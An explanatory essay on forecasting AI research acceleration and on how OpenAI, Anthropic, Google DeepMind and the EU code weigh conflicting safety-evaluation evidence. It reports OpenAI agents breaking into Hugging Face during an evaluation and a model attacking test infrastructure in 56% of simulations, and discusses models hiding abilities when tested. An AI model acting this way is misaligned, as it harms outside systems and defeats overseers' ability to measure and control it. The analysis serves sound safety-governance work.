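thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That is below the interval for the index, but Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall interval as 1.3 to 3 times. METR also attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so at the bottom of that interval AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range. The central estimate of a twofold speed-up suggests that he was too cautious, but outsiders can't fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

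### AI 2027 and the expert tournament

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. One of its checkable predictions was that in mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The best published score that August was about 75%.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared actual progress on each numerical measure with the progress its scenario had predicted. For example, if a score was forecast to rise from 40 to 80 but reached only 66, it would count as 65% of the predicted pace. The group estimated the overall pace at roughly 65% and judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule. If the whole scenario unfolded at that pace, events set in December 2027 would happen around May 2029.

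The group has changed its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025 a new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than its first model had, mainly because it assumed smaller early gains from using AI in AI research. In April 2026 the group moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster. Only the second change resembles an amended airport forecast, because it came largely from new measurements rather than from rethinking the model.

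Critics still disagree about whether *AI 2027* predicted overly fast progress. Naam thinks it dramatically overestimated AI's abilities, whereas thezvi interprets METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that progress is several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because Naam compares the scenario with how reliably agents perform OpenAI's research tasks, while thezvi compares it with the speed of research at Anthropic. The forecasters' own grading is the fairest test of the original text because it used the measures the text named, but it covers only 2025, when the scenario was still fairly conventional.

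The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has longer-range results. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on earlier questions, predicted scores on several AI tests. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared their forecasts with what happened. On average across four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. (The companies' results count as a success only under some wordings of that question, as discussed earlier.)

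The specialists had given the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the likelihood ratio favours the specialists by nearly 4 to 1. It would favour someone who had said 50% over the specialists by almost 6 to 1. The questions were not independent, though, since one unexpected improvement in language models raised the scores on all of them. The results are good evidence that both groups underestimated AI between 2022 and 2025, but much weaker evidence that either group will underestimate it again.

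### Changing the forecast or the yardstick

When the measured growth and the test change together, we need to know how much each change contributed to the new result. The responses described above differ in this respect.

| Case | Change to the forecast | Change to the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | A faster trend for models since 2024 | New tasks in January and November 2026, and the March correction |
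| AISI's cyber horizons | 8 months replaced by 4.7 | Same tasks and token limit for the trend, with harder networks tested separately |
| METR's developer trials | From a slowdown to a probable speed-up | A new experimental design |
| *AI 2027* | Later dates, then earlier ones | None for grading the original |
| 2022 tournament | None | None |

When METR introduced new tasks in January 2026, it checked whether they had changed its estimate of AI progress. It re-estimated many models on the new tasks, but not the oldest models, so it combined its old estimates for those with the new estimates for the rest. The long-run doubling time was 196 days with either the old estimates or the combined ones, so the new tasks had not created the appearance of faster growth over the full period. Weather services similarly run an old thermometer beside its replacement for a while before removing it.

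The November tasks also require testing some models on both the old and new sets, which is harder to arrange this time. A model from 2024 would fail nearly all the tasks that take a person several days, and a model from late 2026 passes nearly all the short ones, so only a few models in between can connect the two scales. METR can test those models on both sets while they are still available. If a company withdraws them first, it may become impossible to check a 2025 forecast made on the old scale against a horizon measured in 2027.

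## Conflicting evidence in AI safety evaluations

Underestimating an AI system is more serious in a safety evaluation than in a forecast, which can be revised. A company that underestimates how well its system can break into computer networks may release it before the necessary safeguards exist. The largest developers have therefore written policies that link dangerous abilities to precautions.

Most of these policies rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cyberattacks. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on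 them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

A developer cannot measure such an ability directly, so it relies on test scores, the opinions of experts who have tried the model, the trend from earlier models and occasionally a real incident. When these disagree, the developer still has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

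### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose beforehand as a sign that a model may be dangerous. If the evidence isn't clear enough, the company can order a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by experts or a laboratory study. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

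When sources conflict, OpenAI promises a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. It has no rule for which source prevails, so a high score doesn't automatically put a model over the threshold.

Doubt about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold doesn't automatically count as crossing it, but it does have consequences. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross. It requires extra protection during development for models that have reached the Critical threshold or "are forecasted to reach" it, so a forecast alone can be enough. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to use it, so a low score doesn't rule out greater capability.

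Evidence for relaxing safeguards has to meet a higher standard. If another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" this and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase.

OpenAI's framework sets few deadlines. OpenAI tests each covered model before deployment and again after a significant change in how people can use it, but not at a set interval. The advisory group can fast-track urgent cases, but this process has no time limit either. If information suggests that safeguards are failing, OpenAI promises to check it and review the safeguards. No similar rule requires OpenAI to reassess a model's capability rating after the model carries out a real attack, although a successful break-in is evidence of the model's ability as well as of weak safeguards.

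### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the hack until a week later. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. GPT-6 Astra, then still in development, had no part in it.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and didn't classify the model as Critical.

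OpenAI acted on the doubt anyway. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and it began monitoring every use of the model with tools, as well as training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) estimates that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Many of the paused tasks had not resumed by then. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, but it blamed the Hugging Face break-in for that pause, so we can't attribute the whole delay to the doubt about Astra.

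On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical. The company gave several pieces of evidence, which differ a good deal in strength:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training.
- It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed more recently. Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text to do it.
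- During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed.
- In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

The perfect score is the weakest evidence here. The undisclosed flaws are among the strongest, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had published. But the published examples cover a handful of systems, and the definition of Critical requires attacks on "many". OpenAI's summary also describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser condition than working without human intervention. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, but based on what it did publish, the rating looks like a reasonable judgement rather than a direct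 result of the tests.

Later evidence about a related model made the claim of "many" more believable. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that researchers had used this specialised model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. OpenAI also reported working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Software makers can check such findings themselves, unlike a score on an internal test.

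OpenAI was unsure for 25 days whether Astra was Critical. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. That requirement didn't strictly apply while Astra was only possibly Critical, and OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work under the stricter controls. By the time it labeled Astra Critical, it had judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's interim controls were substantial, but a less careful company could leave a model's status unresolved for months to avoid a halt. A deadline for deciding the status would prevent that.

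OpenAI also tested whether Astra would behave like the agents in the Hugging Face incident, using simulations where it could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The contrast is encouraging, but even zero attempts in 100 independent tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The test also measured what Astra tends to do, so it isn't evidence against the finding about what Astra is able to do.

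OpenAI has since moved towards asking for evidence of safety before it proceeds. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing major training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added in November that the company now requires a safety review between stages of development, and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

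### Anthropic's policy and the doubling of progress

Anthropic used to have a rule, in version 2.2 of its policy, that it had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. The rule became harder to apply as models improved. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

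Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), one reason was that the company's biology tests could neither exclude nor prove a high risk. The new version dropped the promise to pause training when safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, argued that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, analysts at the research centre GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

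Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, handles doubt differently for different thresholds. The sabotage threshold covers any AI system that could "plausibly" do serious damage if it tried. For weapons that people with basic technical training could make with AI help, the company keeps its existing protections running regardless, so it matters little whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

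Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically. The second condition has two main parts. Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the earlier rate of progress, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. A forecast of the doubling can therefore satisfy the first part, and Anthropic doesn't have to show that automation caused much of it.

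Twice the rate means as much progress in one year as the earlier rate would have produced in two. The February wording could also have meant that AI had doubled researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified in April that it did not mean this. The twelvefold productivity that employees reported by November would have far exceeded a threshold of doubled productivity.

METR's outside estimate, described in the last section, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, just below the policy's threshold of 2. If we treat its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is roughly 40%. The policy's definition doesn't specify how likely crossing the threshold must be. A company that acts only when crossing is more likely than not would therefore wait, while one that acts whenever it can't rule out crossing would already have acted.

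The answer also depends on which models are included and which period is the baseline. thezvi points out that the estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document and reached 1.9 when METR included recent unreleased models. The policy compares present progress with progress in a period when AI contributed little to research. If AI had already sped up progress by 10% in the baseline period used for the 1.9 estimate, the ratio to a baseline without that speedup would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1.

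Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought that Anthropic had probably already passed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

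Anthropic makes these determinations itself, with some outside checks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes risk reports every three to six months and points at which company officers, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can use a veto. The trust is an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

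Anthropic tried to build a forecast into its testing. Its first policy, from 2023, called for tests with a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in training scale, so that they would give warning before a model became dangerous. A year later the company conceded that it couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using its methods, and had relied on observations and rough predictions instead.

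### Google DeepMind and the European code

Google DeepMind uses a similar buffer. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets an "alert threshold" on its tests below each dangerous level, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. The alert is meant to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress is faster than expected, Google may test more often or move the threshold. This is a good way to combine a forecast with an observation, provided the forecast of progress is roughly right.

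The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, but they must explain their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also add a safety margin that accounts for weak testing, later improvements in the model and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Accounting for past accuracy requires an error record like those weather centres keep, and few AI developers have a long one.

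The European chapter has the clearest triggers. A developer must update its report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. Serious incidents have separate deadlines for a first report, including two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and fifteen for some other harms.

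| | Who decides | How doubt counts | When a new assessment is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, subject to the board | It doesn't count as crossing, but a forecast of Critical requires extra safeguards | Before covered releases and after significant changes, with no regular interval |
| Anthropic | The company, with some powers for its trust | Plausible sabotage is enough, while dramatic acceleration needs a finding | Every three to six months, with off-cycle updates for individual models |
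| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The company's own governance bodies | An alert starts a response before the dangerous level | When a new version is meaningfully more capable |
| European code | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | The developer must allow for it in a safety margin | When new evidence undermines the safety case, and generally every six months for top models |

Kalshi ranks its sources before anyone trades. The OpenAI, Google and European texts contain no such ranking, and neither does Anthropic's table of threshold definitions. A fixed ranking would probably work badly for safety evaluations, since the same test can be the best evidence in one case and faulty in another. But without one, whoever weighs the evidence has a lot of freedom, and in all four systems the first person to do so works for the developer.

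### Biology: the novice trial and the developers' tests

AI risks are harder to evaluate in biology than in cybersecurity because nobody can safely test the final step. Researchers can run a browser exploit on a spare computer and see whether it works. For biological weapons, they have to study harmless substitutes and judge how much the results reveal about the real danger.

In the most direct study so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted practical tasks that together resemble a procedure for producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core of the procedure, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

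Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so different results for a couple of participants could have reversed the order. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, which can't exclude a near-tripling of success or a large reduction. The data favour no difference over a doubling of the success rate by only about 2.6 to 1, if each hypothesis is given the base rate that fits it best. Hong and colleagues also found that the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not by enough to be conclusive.

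Developers' tests of newer models have produced much more alarming results. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift" well-resourced groups trying to cause harm. The trial and Anthropic's finding concern different models and different people, so we cannot choose between them just because the trial was randomised and took place in a real laboratory, or because Anthropic's finding is newer.

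The trial used models from mid-2025 and participants with little experience, so its result is weak evidence of how much a model released a year later helps a team with money and trained biologists. Such a team already has the practical skills that novices lack, so it may gain more from good advice. Conversely, advice that impresses an expert may not help a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying.

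The tests also measure different stages of the work. The biology tests in OpenAI's framework cover sensitive information, advice on laboratory problems and the ability to order materials online. A model can do well on all of these while its user still fails in the laboratory, and the trial suggests that this happened often in 2025. The developers' tests can therefore overstate the risk from novices. They are still useful for detecting improvement between models because a company can run them in days. A laboratory trial takes months, and the models it tested are out of date by the time the results appear.

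Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5 depends on how the company worded its threshold. Despite the reported uplift, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for *novel* weapons, which requires a model to replace the rare specialists such a project would otherwise need. Significant help is less than replacement, so the two statements don't contradict each other, though a critic can object to where Anthropic put the threshold.

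A new trial with current models could resolve more of the disagreement. Because so few participants complete the whole procedure, it would need several hundred of them, or it could use intermediate steps as its main measure. It should also include people with some training. Until then, the 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt large claims about what novices could do with the models of that time, but it is weak evidence for removing safeguards from later models.

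### When the test itself is faulty

Some conflicts disappear once someone checks the test. The programming test SWE-bench is the best-documented example. In 2024, OpenAI had people screen the original set and kept 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified, because many of the others were unclear or had unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the audited problems (59.4%), or 16% of the whole set of 500, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

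A system that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, slightly less than *AI 2027* had forecast for mid-2025, so faulty marking could explain part of the forecast's error. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. The two faults partly offset each other, but not necessarily exactly or by the same amount for different models. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

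Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics questions, and issued a corrected version in June 2026. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. As with METR's March correction, forecasts scored on the old figures needed rescoring.

A sound test can also give very different results under different set-ups. In September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, when the ARC Prize Foundation ran it with the standard software it uses for every company's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. Both scores are valid. The first is better for comparing Astra with competitors, while the second is closer to what Astra can do with software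 suited to it.

For a capability threshold, the second kind of score usually matters more, because an attacker will choose the best tools available. OpenAI's framework also calls for the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. But a forecast made for the standard set-up should be scored on that set-up. Otherwise, a change in software would add 37 points to the forecaster's apparent error.

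### Whether the more worrying evidence should prevail

A simple rule would be to act on the most worrying credible evidence, much as the less favourable of two weather sources can stop a flight. The best argument for this rule is that success on these tests is more informative than failure. A model that breaks into a hardened browser has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have lacked the right tools, enough time or a better prompt. A later, more capable set-up often turns such a failure into a success.

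The two mistakes are also not equally bad. If missing a Critical model would be 100 times as bad as a needless alarm, then by the calculation used earlier for fog forecasts, a company should act whenever the probability that a model is Critical is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. Safeguards also take time to build. OpenAI needed several weeks to build Astra's, so waiting for certainty would have meant either a longer delay or a period without safeguards.

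The same calculation shows the weakness of the rule. Few people could put the chance that a leading model is dangerous below 1%, so nearly every new one would set off the alarm. More testing adds false alarms. If a company runs ten independent tests and each has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating danger, a harmless model has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Under a strict worst-evidence rule, the company could reduce its alarms by running fewer tests, which would defeat the rule's purpose. Requiring a second, different test to confirm a surprising result would reduce false alarms without rewarding companies for testing less, as long as precautions stay in place in the meantime.

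False alarms do harm besides costing money. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense, and that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. A defender who loses access for a month may leave a flaw unfixed that an attacker finds by other means. Anthropic's argument about competitors also applies, because a careful company that stops often may fall behind less careful ones. But that argument is convenient for any company that would rather not stop, so it needs evidence about what competitors are doing.

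The consequences of a mistake depend heavily on what the alarm triggers. Extra monitoring and tighter access are easy to reverse, so it makes sense to impose them on the basis of a doubt, as OpenAI did on 7 August. A permanent ban on a model would need much better evidence. A halt of several months is harder to judge, because the company can lift it but can't recover what it lost in the meantime.

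A more basic objection to precaution is that it can turn into a claim that no test could refute. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. Suppose a harmless model gets a low score on a dangerous task 95% of the time, and a dangerous one gets a low score 20% of the time because it hides its ability or the testers miss it. A low score is then almost five times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, so it is evidence that the model is harmless. If someone insists that a dangerous model would *always* hide its ability, a low score is no longer evidence that the model is harmless.

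The hypothesis that a model has a hidden ability can still be tested. If it is true, for example, a little extra training on the task should raise the score sharply, or the model's written reasoning should sometimes mention the test. If several such checks find nothing, the suspicion should weaken. Someone who would dismiss every result is not using the tests as evidence and should argue for caution on other grounds.

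A reassuring claim can be just as hard to refute. If a company announces that a model is below a threshold on the basis of overall judgement and redacts the reasons, outsiders can't identify a result that would have changed its conclusion. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the details would help others accelerate. Outside reviewers who can see the unredacted evidence can reduce this problem, especially if the company tells them before testing begins which results would put the model above the threshold and which would put it below.
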